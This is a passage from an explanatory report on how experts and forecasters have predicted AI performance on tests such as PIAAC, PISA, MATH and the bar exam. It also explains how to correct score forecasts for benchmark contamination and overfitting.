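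The experts' ratings differed this time because of the year allowed for preparation. Research on mathematical reasoning was moving quickly in 2022. Google, for example, had just developed Minerva, a language model fine-tuned for quantitative problems. The three experts with middle or high ratings argued that AI was so close to solving the test that a development project would succeed within a year. The expert with the lowest ratings judged only existing techniques, which could not yet solve the test, but also thought AI would probably solve it within a year.

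An expert who expected success in ten months could therefore have answered 0 per cent when rating current techniques, or 100 per cent when rating the finished project. Allowing for a year of further work had done little harm when progress was slow, because that work would have improved existing techniques only slightly. When progress was fast, the allowance turned a rating of current ability into a short-range forecast. The OECD concluded that it needed to shorten the period.

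The new instructions may have brought the experts' ratings somewhat closer together. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) reports that in numeracy, the standard deviation of the experts' average ratings fell from 35 points among the original 11 to 24 among the four specialists. But the OECD changed the experts at the same time as the instructions, and the specialists' greater knowledge of the field could alone have brought their answers closer. Four ratings are also too few to measure spread reliably.

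### Science questions and a larger group

The OECD ran its third study in 2022 to find out whether a larger group of experts would give better ratings. It used 20 science questions that PISA had already published. Most consist of text, and they cover topics such as nutrition, disease and climate. Twelve experts from the earlier work received the questions in advance, rated them and discussed the results online. The OECD also approached 189 new experts, of whom 63 showed interest and 33 completed the survey. These 33 had a month to answer and no contact with one another.

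In a discussion, an expert who knows about a recent system can tell the others about it, but a confident speaker can also sway them. When many people answer separately, no one can sway the others, and random errors tend to cancel out. But adding more people does not help if they all misunderstand the question in the same way.

| Difficulty of the questions | Confidence of the 12 earlier experts (%) | Confidence of the 33 new experts (%) |
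|---|---|---|
| Easy (Levels 1 and 2) | 78 | 73 |
| Medium (Levels 3 and 4) | 62 | 53 |
| Hard (Levels 5 and 6) | 56 | 45 |

The experts' average confidence that AI could solve the PISA questions was 61 per cent. This figure is not comparable with the 80 per cent for literacy, which is a share of questions. If every expert were 61 per cent confident about every question, a majority vote that counted anything above 50 per cent as a yes would give AI a score of 100 per cent.

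The experts disagreed much less than they had about numeracy. The standard deviation of their average ratings was between 14 and 18 points, about the same as for literacy. The literacy experts had used the old instructions, so the new instructions probably explain only part of the lower disagreement. Both sets of questions were mostly text, which may have mattered more.

The new experts were somewhat less confident than the earlier ones, but both groups gave lower ratings as the questions got harder. The OECD concluded that the larger group had not added enough to justify its cost, and that small groups of experts who knew the project were good enough. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 33 were volunteers, and payment had strongly influenced who took part. The chapter's credits list 33 outside contributors besides the four numeracy specialists, and 12 of them worked at the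 Polytechnic University of Valencia, where one of the original experts is a professor. If these were the 33 participants, as seems likely from the matching number, more than a third of the new group came from one university.

The OECD could also check the ratings against results from GPT-3.5, a model released before the experts answered, which had got 12 of 16 of the same questions right. Such a check is possible only when someone can run a suitable system on the test. By 2023, the OECD was moving toward testing AI systems directly. Each round of ratings took the experts several hours and OECD staff much longer, and the experts had not reached agreement on numeracy.

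### From ratings to capability indicators

The OECD decided to combine direct measures, such as benchmark results, with expert judgement. The experts would choose and interpret the tests. They would also rate AI's ability themselves where no good test existed, for instance because a task was still far beyond AI or because companies saw no profit in automating it.

The OECD published the resulting AI Capability Indicators in 2025 as a trial version. They cover nine human abilities, including language, creativity, problem solving, object manipulation and what the OECD calls robotic intelligence. Each ability has a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, such as finding web pages, and Level 5 covers everything people can do with that ability.

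According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, experts review benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, then rate AI at the highest level at which it performs in a "robust and reliable way". The OECD still occasionally uses tests made for people, but now values them mainly as models for designing new tests for AI.

In November 2024, the OECD rated AI between Level 2 and Level 3 across its nine scales. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, large language models such as GPT-4o reached Level 3 in language. They did not rate higher partly because they made up facts and had little ability to keep learning. Robotic intelligence and manipulation were at Level 2. These ratings are now two years old and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

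The demand for robust performance improves on the PIAAC votes, because the system with one solver per question type would not meet it if small changes to the questions made the system fail. But some ambiguity between the narrow and general readings remains. The OECD rates the state of the art as a whole and says that any particular system may lack some parts of an ability, so evidence for different parts of a level could come from different systems. The OECD also acknowledges that developers may find it hard to combine narrow applications into one general system. AI could therefore reach a high level on all nine scales before any single system had all nine abilities.

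The OECD (2026) has since matched its AI capability indicators to the demands of different occupations. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative work came closest to what AI can do, while work that relies on judgement, social contact or varied physical activity was further away. The OECD does not present this as a forecast of job losses, which would also depend on costs, regulation and how firms organise the work. An employer would also have to consider whether one system can do everything the job requires or whether somebody has to connect several systems.

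The OECD planned to keep consulting experts through a panel that would start in 2026 and answer questions every month about abilities that public benchmarks don't cover. Nobody can settle a disagreement about those abilities by running a test, so the panel could split as the numeracy group did unless each question specifies the system, the range of tasks and the date.

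## How the experts' forecasts compared with later results

Between 2021 and 2026, people who forecast AI's test scores mostly guessed too low, and their largest errors were in mathematics. It is harder to say whether they also underestimated AI's ability, because nearly all the questions they answered were about scores.

### Sixteen science questions

In 2023, the OECD compared its experts' ratings of 16 PISA science questions, made the year before, with the results researchers had obtained by giving the questions to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 answered 12 of the 16 correctly, including all those at the two easiest levels. The OECD reports that the experts had given high ratings to 11 of these 12 and an average of 47 per cent to the other. They had also rated two of the four questions that GPT-3.5 failed as likely solvable, at 55 and 62 per cent.

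If an average rating above 50 per cent counts as a yes, the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions. Someone who said yes to every question would have been right about 12, so this is only weak evidence that the experts could tell which questions AI would find hard. They were also rating a system that a team had spent up to a year adapting to the test. GPT-3.5 had no such preparation, and might have solved the other two questions if it had.

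The OECD had published all the questions as examples from the 2006 and 2015 rounds of PISA, so GPT-3.5 may have been trained on them and their answers. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the experts could predict GPT-3.5's score than that they could predict its ability, because it might have done worse on unpublished questions about the same science.

### Reading and science ahead of mathematics

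The same project tested GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, GPT-3.5 solved 73 per cent of the reading questions and 66 per cent of the science questions, while GPT-4 solved 85 and 84 per cent. Both models did better than the average student. In mathematics, the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that GPT-3.5 solved 35 per cent and GPT-4 solved 40 per cent, while students averaged 51. Another OECD article gives 28 and 46 per cent for the two models, so even a known model's past score can be uncertain by several points.

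The experts disagreed about numeracy, but by majority vote they expected AI to solve 66 per cent of the PIAAC numeracy questions. About six months after the last expert answered, GPT-4 solved 40 per cent of the PISA mathematics questions. This result fits the pessimists' view that general systems were still weak at this kind of mathematics. It doesn't refute the optimists, because PISA is a different test and nobody had adapted GPT-4 to it.

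### The forecast for 2026

In its follow-up, the OECD also asked its experts to predict AI's performance five years ahead. It had asked about ten years in 2016, but shortened the period because the experts were more confident about the nearer future. They were used to predicting three to five years of research when they applied for grants. The OECD reports that they expected AI to be able to solve all the PIAAC literacy and numeracy questions by 2026. For numeracy, they pointed to new mathematics benchmarks and growing interest in models that handle images as well as text.

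The experts were probably not forecasting a perfect score. Under the OECD's majority rule, most experts can say yes to every question and still expect AI to miss a few. For example, a system with a 95 per cent chance of solving each of the 57 literacy questions has only about a 5 per cent chance of solving them all (0.95⁵⁷), assuming its errors are independent.

Nobody appears to have published a test of current models on the PIAAC questions, so the forecast can't be checked directly. The closest evidence is *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026), which tested models on 14 reading and 11 mathematics questions from PISA in 43 languages, asking each question five times. With reasoning set to high, Claude Opus 4.5 got all 125 answers right in English and GPT-5.1 got 121, or 96.8 per cent. Across all the languages, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 96.6 per cent and GPT-5.1 averaged 95.7 per cent.

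These questions were also public, and the models may have trained on them. However, GPT-5.1's average fell to 78.9 per cent when it answered without reasoning first. A model that had memorised the answers should rely less on reasoning, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the high score. But reasoning may also help a model recall something it has seen.

A more serious limitation is that Sapenov and Savelka used only multiple-choice questions in plain text, while the PIAAC numeracy test includes pictures, maps and charts. In *PISA-Bench*, Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025) tested models on 122 older PISA questions with images. GPT-4o did best, scoring 71 per cent in English. Questions about space and geometry were especially hard, with error rates of 50 to 79 per cent across the languages tested. In one such question, the solver has to work out how a construction of dice looks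 from above.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The proofs AI has produced since then don't settle the question either, because a system can be excellent at mathematics and still miscount bottles partly hidden by packaging.

The forecast of literacy scores was therefore probably right or very nearly right. The numeracy forecast may be right too, but the questions with images remain untested. The recent results are also better evidence of general ability than results from the optimists' collection of separate solvers would have been, because GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 are single models built for general use.

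### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks every June from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters competed on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, for 5,000 dollars in prizes per benchmark. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9 per cent.

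Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results. The forecasters had predicted best scores of 12.7 per cent on MATH and 57.1 per cent on MMLU, but the actual best scores were 50.3 and about 68 per cent. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. The platform's limit on how much uncertainty they could express may explain part of this. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, for a forecast without that limit. They gave only about a 25 per cent chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3 per cent by 2026, and the score reached that level four years early.

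The size of the MATH error depended heavily on the closing date. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3 per cent on the day the forecasts fell due. One day earlier, the best score was about 7 per cent, so the same forecast would have been too high. The forecasters' longer-term prediction of just over 50 per cent by June 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high, was clearly too low. On a similar question from the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), the result at the start of 2025 was 94.8 per cent.

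The forecasters also underestimated progress on a benchmark of short videos, but they overestimated progress on the fourth benchmark, which uses small pictures altered to mislead the system. It was the only one of the four designed to test whether a system still performs well when someone deliberately changes the input. One benchmark can't establish a pattern, but scores on ordinary questions can rise quickly while this kind of reliability improves more slowly.

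Forecasts for the second year were better. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the best MATH score was 69.6 per cent, slightly below the middle of his forecast. The MMLU score was somewhat above the middle of his forecast, but far outside Hypermind's range. In 2022, Steinhardt had suspected that AI researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. By 2023 he ranked AI experts above general forecasters, and suggested that researchers forecast better when they have to write down numbers than when they talk casually.

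He credited the MMLU record mainly to a larger model with more training, because GPT-4 had set it without any fine-tuning. The MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that its developers had fine-tuned on mathematical text and on worked solutions in a set format, so some of that gain was due to preparing the model for that type of task.

GPT-4 later reached 84.3 per cent on MATH with a tool for running programs, but the forecasting contest's rules excluded calculators, as the original competitions do. A forecaster who expected the higher score but overlooked this rule would have been wrong about the contest result despite being right about what the system could do.

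### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened:

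| Outcome | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

An event with a probability of 8.6 per cent sometimes happens, so no single row proves that anyone was wrong. The four outcomes also aren't independent. Better language models contributed to all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. But on every question, both groups had expected less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters had expected less than the other group.

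The participants greatly overestimated the pace of progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. That comparison covers all 38 questions, many of which were about slow changes or rare events that didn't happen, so it doesn't show that a simple rule would have predicted AI scores well. Someone who assumed no change on MATH in 2021 would have missed by even more than the Hypermind forecasters did.

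### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better in a survey that asked 421 people to predict AI progress by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. They were an unusually optimistic group, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts.

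| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast almost exactly matched the later score, but it was probably too low as an estimate of ability, because the score came from the old version of the benchmark, whose faulty problems lowered scores. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters predicted 88 per cent, which was higher than the actual result. A model could reach that score, or the 87 per cent that Pimpale and colleagues predicted, only by passing some of the faulty tasks.

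The same people expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability, since it also depends on prices and marketing, but a company can't raise it much by training on test questions.

A panel of less optimistic experts was further off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. In late 2025, the panel's median forecast was that the best 2026 score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 per cent. The experts expected 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the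 Future of AI Research and Development*.

This benchmark regularly replaces its problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the score. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, which gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The forecasting question also counts the best score, so a later, lower score doesn't offset a lucky result on one small set. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but perhaps by less than they appear.

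In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's January forecast of the tasks AI would complete with 50 per cent success, which already looked too conservative by early March.

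The panel's largest known error concerns mathematics outside any benchmark. In 2025, the experts gave a 60 per cent probability that by 2040 AI would substantially assist in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a prize of a million dollars. OpenAI's system had solved one of them, the Yang–Mills problem, by November 2026.

### Distrust of tests, or a misjudged pace?

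There are two likely reasons why the forecasts were too low. Forecasters may have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Or they may have distrusted the tests and lowered their forecasts, as if they had been asked to predict ability rather than test scores. That would be a mistake, because overfitting raises the score on a public test.

Some of the OECD's experts gave lower ratings because they were thinking of general ability. In the contests and surveys, however, the evidence suggests that forecasters mainly misjudged how fast AI would improve.

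The errors are too large for overfitting alone to explain. The MATH forecast for 2022 was about 38 points too low, and the one for 2025 was more than 40 points too low. By comparison, the largest score gap that Zhang and colleagues found on GSM8K was about 8 points, and the lead that newer models gained from practice was 19 points, some of which may have been real skill. These figures come from a different benchmark, so they are only a rough guide to MATH. If they are anywhere near right, a forecaster who had predicted the models' ability correctly would still have forecast a much higher score than 12.7 per cent. The 11-point error on MMLU is small enough that overfitting could account for more of it.

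Forecasters also underestimated AI on problems where memorising questions could hardly have helped. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, and nobody had an answer to the Yang–Mills problem. If the forecasts had been too low only because test scores were inflated, AI should have done about as well on these problems as forecasters expected.

The reasons people gave support the same conclusion. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. Of the few dozen people who explained their forecasts in the survey about 2025, some expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified because companies were tuning their models for it, which is a good reason to forecast a higher score. On Cybench, where the forecasts were too low, people wrote that the tasks were hard or that companies would be reluctant to publish high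 scores. Epoch AI doesn't mention distrust of the test among the main reasons.

Distrust may still have lowered some people's forecasts, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whose. To find out, an organiser would have to ask each forecaster to predict both the model's score on the public test and its accuracy on matched new items, and testers would have to measure both. Suppose a forecaster predicts a public test score of 50 per cent and the model scores 80. If the model gets 52 per cent on the new items, the forecaster was about right about its ability and had probably predicted that instead of the score. If it gets 78 per cent, the forecaster misjudged how fast models would improve.

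An experiment could measure how often forecasters confuse test scores with ability. An organiser would randomly split a large group in two, then ask one half what score any system could get by any permitted means and the other half how well AI will do on the test. If the second half's forecasts were clearly lower, some of its members probably lowered them because they were thinking of ability. If both halves gave similar forecasts that were too low, the better explanation would be that they misjudged the pace of progress.

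## How to correct a forecast for overfitting

A forecaster who suspects overfitting must decide how much to subtract from a test score, and can subtract too much or too little. None of the studies described so far sets out a full procedure, so the five steps below are an inference from their results. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless they are attributed to a named study.

### Step 1: Decide what to forecast

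A forecast can be about an AI's score on a named test after stated preparation, or about its performance on questions written later. A forecaster who expects leaked questions or heavy practice should raise only the forecast for the named test.

How a model is prepared can decide whether it passes a test. Shin (2026), in *XLaw-JP-27B*, tested Qwen3.8-27B, a model anyone can download, on the multiple-choice section of Japan's 2026 bar exam. In one run without help, it scored 88 out of 175, below the pass mark of 99. Shin then gave it a search tool for statutes and case summaries, fine-tuned it partly on 150 of its own correct answers to past exams, and took the most common of four answers to each question, which raised the score to 130. A forecast that "Qwen3.8-27B will pass" would have been wrong without this preparation and right with it.

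This gain isn't necessarily overfitting, since looking up the law is a useful skill and Shin used no 2026 questions in training. But the prepared system answered only 62 of 120 questions correctly on the patent attorney exams, and it needed about 78 to pass.

A good forecasting question specifies the edition of the test, the date, the scoring rule, and the training, tools and number of attempts allowed. If the forecast is a percentile, the question must also specify the group of people the AI is compared with.

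### Step 2: Correct a known score

Suppose the forecaster has a system's score and wants to know how it would do on new questions of the same kind. Let S be the score, m the share of questions that the system has fitted, f its accuracy on those questions, and g its accuracy on the rest. Then

S = m × f + (1 − m) × g

and so

g = (S − m × f) / (1 − m)

This is the earlier formula for leaked items, but without the assumption that the system gets every leaked item right. If a system scores 80 per cent, has fitted 30 per cent of the questions and gets 95 per cent of those right, g is (0.80 − 0.285) / 0.70, or about 0.74, so the forecaster should expect about 74 per cent on new questions.

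| Share of questions fitted, m (%) | Accuracy on the rest, g (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 10 | 78 |
| 20 | 76 |
| 30 | 74 |
| 50 | 65 |
| 70 | 45 |

When m is small, the correction is only a few points and a rough estimate of m is good enough. The correction grows quickly once m is above a half. In this example m can't be more than 84 per cent, because the fitted questions alone would then bring the score above 80.

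The calculation assumes that the fitted questions are as hard as the rest. If they are easier, and the system would have got 90 per cent of them right without fitting, it would have scored 78.5 per cent on the whole test, so fitting added only 1.5 points. If they are harder, and it would have got only half of them right, fitting added 13.5 points.

A large m also makes the estimate of g depend heavily on f. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax-law questions, estimates contamination at about 90 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 30 per cent for GPT-4.1. When they answered one type of question directly, Gemini 3 Pro got 94.85 per cent right and GPT-4.1 got 85.66 per cent. If each model had fitted all its contaminated questions, raising f from 0.95 to 1 would lower g from 81.7 to 79.5 per cent for GPT-4.1, but from 93.5 to 48.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The formula is useless when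 g varies this much, and g has to be measured with new questions. The newer models in the study tended to be both more contaminated and more accurate, so their higher scores could come from memory, ability or both.

### Exposure is not the same as fitting

The share m is hard to measure. Developers can count the test questions that appear in their training data, but a model may have gained nothing from many of them. Figures in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) show how much this matters. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for extracts from each test question and reported the model's accuracy with and without the questions it found. The table compares the true accuracy on unmatched questions with the g that a forecaster would have calculated by treating every matched question as fitted and setting f to 0.95.

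| Test | Questions matched (%) | Score (%) | Calculated g (%) | Accuracy on unmatched questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 82 | 73 | below 0 | 60 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 39 | 76 | 64 | 84 |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | 35 | 83 | 76 | 88 |
| AP World History, multiple choice | 27 | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25 | 67 | 58 | 66 |

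For the LSAT, the calculated figure is 20 points too low. GPT-4 got only 64 per cent of the matched questions right, so they were probably harder than the others. For AP English Literature, an American school exam, the formula gives a negative accuracy, which is impossible, so GPT-4 can't have fitted all the matched questions to that degree. OpenAI searched only for the text of the question or its accompanying passage, not the answer, so a match could be an extract from a novel that appears on many websites. The search could also miss reworded copies, so some of the unmatched questions may not have been new to the model.

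*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also reports virtually no effect on the score for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, though it estimates that 52 per cent of the set was contaminated. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared more than 20 models on exposed and unexposed questions. Exposure did not always raise scores, and most models did best on questions that had appeared together with their answers. A forecaster who has only a count of exposed questions should therefore start with those whose answers were also exposed, and try several values of m below that count.

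If the developer publishes a score for the unexposed questions, the forecaster needs neither m nor f. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls the difference between the full score and the score on those questions the "estimated performance gain". In the example with a score of 80 per cent, the gain is about 6 points. The gain depends on how closely a training text must resemble a question to count as a match. For each benchmark, Llama 3's developers chose the threshold that produced the largest significant gain. This makes them less likely to miss an effect but tends to exaggerate it, much as publishing the best of many variants exaggerates a score.

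### Step 3: Weigh the score as evidence of general ability

The corrected score still only estimates performance on questions of the same kind. To judge whether a system has general ability, a forecaster has to compare how often capable and incapable systems get such a score. The forecaster first has to define "capable", for example as being able to get at least 75 per cent on questions from the whole school mathematics syllabus.

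Let p be the probability that the system is capable, as the forecaster sees it before learning the score. Let a be the probability that a capable system scores high, and b the probability that an incapable one does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability:

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If p = 0.30, a = 0.95 and b = 0.20, the score raises the probability that the system is capable to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.14), or 0.67. If incapable systems often fit this test, so that b is 0.70, the same score raises it only to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.49), or 0.37.

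If incapable systems were as likely as capable ones to score high (b = a), a high score would be no evidence, and the probability that the system is capable would stay at 0.30. It would fall below 0.30 only if incapable systems were more likely to score high, which is rare. A forecaster who suspects overfitting and responds to a high score by lowering the probability below its pre-test value has therefore usually over-corrected.

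Good results on new questions can restore much of the lost confidence. If the system in the second case also does well on newly written questions, where b is back at 0.20, the probability rises from 0.37 to 0.73. This assumes that ability is the only thing linking the two results.

### Step 4: Replace guesses with measured gaps

Values such as 0.20 and 0.70 are guesses until somebody tests similar models on similar questions. The score gaps that researchers have measured with reworded questions and matched new ones are a better starting point, as are comparisons between old and new editions of an exam.

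*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compares models' accuracy on the 2019 to 2024 exams of JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, with their accuracy on the May 2025 exam.

| Model | 2019–2024 papers (%) | 2025 paper (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.8 | 79.5 | −5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4 | 80.5 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7 | 77.4 | −4.3 |
| o3 | 77.4 | 72.7 | −4.7 |
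| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.0 | 43.8 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 44.5 | 45.0 | +0.5 |

The four strongest models lost about 4 points on average. If a similar model scored 85 per cent on the published papers, a forecaster could predict 81 per cent for the next paper, with a wide margin of error. The 2025 set has only 190 questions, some of which are the same question in English and Hindi, so the standard error of a score near 80 per cent is at least 3 points. The 2025 paper may also have been harder.

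*mmJEE-Eval* concludes that the closed models had memorised more than the open ones, whose scores mostly held steady or improved. But Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, had the largest drop. The weakest open models scored close to guessing and gained 1 or 2 points, while random guessing gained 1 point. A forecaster can't use their results to tell whether the 2025 paper was harder or memory had helped the stronger models.

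A measured gap already includes the effects of m and f, so a forecaster who uses one should skip the calculation in step 2. Measurements can also improve step 3. If 20 comparable models did badly on new questions and 14 of them had scored high on the public test, the value of 0.70 for b would be an estimate from data.

The models and tests have to be comparable. A weak model's gap on school arithmetic in 2023 is a poor guide to a strong model's gap on a law exam in 2026.

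### Step 5: Ask experts two separate questions

Where no suitable results exist, the forecaster has to rely on experts. The OECD's numeracy panel split because some members had a narrow system in mind and others a general one, so an organiser should ask every expert about both. For a school mathematics exam, the questions could be:

- **Narrow:** What score will the best AI system get on the June 2027 paper, if its developers may train it on every past paper and build any software they like for this exam?
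- **General:** In June 2027, what share of new questions from the whole syllabus, including unfamiliar formats, will the best general-purpose model answer correctly, if nobody has prepared it for the exam?

Both questions describe the system and give a date a few months away. A longer preparation period would mix current ability with expected research, as happened when the OECD allowed a year.

The OECD suggested that experts might agree more easily if they read one another's descriptions of the system they had in mind. It's safer still for the organiser to write one description of each system for all of them.

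Both questions should be compulsory. The OECD once added an optional question about which parts of a task AI could do if it couldn't do the whole task. Only a few experts answered it, and the OECD dropped it from later surveys.

The organiser can average the answers to the narrow question and to the general question separately, but should not average the two together. Suppose three experts read an ambiguous question narrowly and forecast 90 per cent, and three read it generally and forecast 40 per cent. Averaging all six forecasts gives 65 per cent, which none of the experts forecast.

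Asking both questions also provides a check on the answers. Developers could always enter the general-purpose model in the exam, so the general forecast shouldn't be higher than the narrow one if the questions are equally hard. An expert whose general forecast is higher has probably misread one of the questions.

### Correcting too much

Past forecasts of AI scores have mostly been too low, and an unnecessary discount would have made them worse. One way to over-correct is to take the same number of points off every model. The formula in step 2 can be written as

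S − g = m × (f − g)

so the correction depends on how much room the system had to improve. Suppose that two systems have each memorised 30 per cent of a test perfectly. One would get 40 per cent of the other questions right, and its score is 18 points too high. The other would get 97 per cent right, and its score is less than 1 point too high. Taking 10 points off both would be too little for the first and far too much for the second.

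Another mistake is to lower a score for leaked answers when the answers couldn't have leaked. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a test for which Thai bar examiners wrote three new essay questions and model answers before collecting any responses, so no AI model could have trained on them. Three questions are very few, though, and models may have trained on similar ones. A forecaster predicting scores on essays about other subjects should widen the range for those reasons, but shouldn't lower the score for leaks.

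Forecasters can also count the same doubt twice. In step 3, b rose from 0.20 to 0.70 because incapable systems could fit the test. If leaked questions were the only reason and the forecaster already removed their effect in step 2, b should go back to about 0.20, which raises the probability of general ability from 0.37 to 0.67. If practice on the type of question remains a concern, b might be 0.40, which makes the probability 0.50. Experts' answers to the general question need no further discount, because that question already excludes special preparation.

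### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at around the 90th percentile. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work. GPT-4 is long out of date, but its result is a useful test of the procedure because Martínez (2024) examined it in detail in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*.

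The first step is to hold the prompting constant. Martínez found that GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5 per cent when given detailed instructions and worked examples. Those scores correspond to about the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time test takers. The added instructions and examples raised the score by 8.6 points, which is more than most of the gaps that researchers have attributed to overfitting.

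For the second step, OpenAI found no bar exam questions in the training data, so m is 0 and the score needs no correction. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) objects that outsiders can't verify this. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) tested an earlier model on an official practice exam, bought in the belief that a model was unlikely to have learned from it. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got 75.6 per cent, almost exactly the original 75.7. That confirms the scoring but can't rule out memorisation, because those questions had also been on sale. A cautious forecaster could try m = 0.10 and f = 0.95, which lowers the score from 75.7 per cent to about 74.

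The percentile was a much bigger problem. Martínez traced the 90th-percentile figure to a chart for the February exam in Illinois, and compared GPT-4 with other groups of test takers.

| Comparison group | Whole exam (percentile) | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
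| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

(The abstract gives 48 instead of 45 for the last group.) Martínez had to estimate the figures for first-time and successful candidates by assuming that scores follow a bell curve, because the exam's owner doesn't publish percentiles.

Many February candidates have already failed the exam once. The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2025* (2026) gives figures for each state. In Missouri, repeaters made up 55 per cent of candidates in February and 14 per cent in July. In July, 33 per cent of repeaters passed, compared with 86 per cent of first-time candidates.

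The whole group's scores can also change from year to year. According to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026), the national average on the multiple-choice part fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, on a scale that runs to 200. If first-time candidates' scores fell by the same amount, a model with GPT-4's score would have moved up about 3 percentile points without getting any better.

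The written score is less certain than the multiple-choice score. The graders were lawyers, but they had no official marking guide and no reported training in marking this exam. They compared GPT-4's answers with published examples of good answers whose marks nobody knew. Martínez calculates that a written score 9 points lower would put GPT-4 below the 5th percentile of candidates who passed, on the written part. The original researchers reject the lower overall percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* They also argued that marking errors were unlikely to change the conclusion that GPT-4 had passed. Martínez largely accepts this, because GPT-4's total was 28 points above the usual pass mark.

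GPT-4's percentile thus fell from about 90 to 45, although its score did not change and there was no evidence that any questions had leaked. A forecaster who took this fall as a sign of overfitting and lowered the score too would be correcting for overfitting that nobody had found.

For the third step, the written part is better evidence of a lawyer's ability because it is closer to what lawyers do. The results on the two parts were so different that each part needs its own forecast. Exams in India show the same pattern with a later model. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on four objective exams. On written papers, all five graders gave its answers a lower total than the human answers, by 9 to 50 points.

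### A bar exam forecast for 2027

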